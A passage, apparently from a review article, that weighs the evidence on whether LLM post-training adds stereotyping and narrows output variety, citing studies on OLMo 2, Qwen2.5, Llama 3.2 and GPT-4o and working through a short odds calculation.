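The experiment by Xiao and colleagues belongs in the second row because they changed the training objective and kept the same reward model. The work of Liu and colleagues also belongs there. Jang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence in the third row, since further training on text other than instruction data didn't narrow the model's answers.

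Evidence about variety doesn't necessarily apply to stereotypes. A method could greatly reduce the range of characters in a model's stories but barely change its associations. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, post-training strengthened the preference for stereotypes about professions by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but weakened it by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

The fourth row includes Soetan's hospital study, which compared a model with the notes it was trained on but didn't retrain it. Such a comparison can show that a model differs from the text researchers counted, but not whether a different method would have removed the difference.

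The three arguments in the last row are common but prove little on their own. Output that overrepresents a group relative to the census is almost as likely if the model only copies its corpus as if it adds bias. Suppose the chance is 90% if the model only copies and 95% if it adds bias. Seeing the skew then multiplies the odds of added bias by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A result as extreme as the near-absence of Muslims from GPT-4 Turbo's stories is stronger evidence of added bias.

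When a prompt fails to correct a skew, it shows that the skew is hard to remove, but not what caused it. Jang and colleagues tried telling GPT-4o about its bias, showing it examples and having it reason step by step, but its answers remained far from the requested distribution. Such prompts could fail because of the model's corpus, its instruction data or its training objective. A prompt that works doesn't rule out an algorithmic cause either, since it may supply information that overrides a distortion the algorithm introduced.

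A result from one closed model reflects one combination of data, method and chance, and outsiders can't retrain the model to separate their effects. Combining the three arguments helps little, because none of them establishes the group's share of comparable training text.
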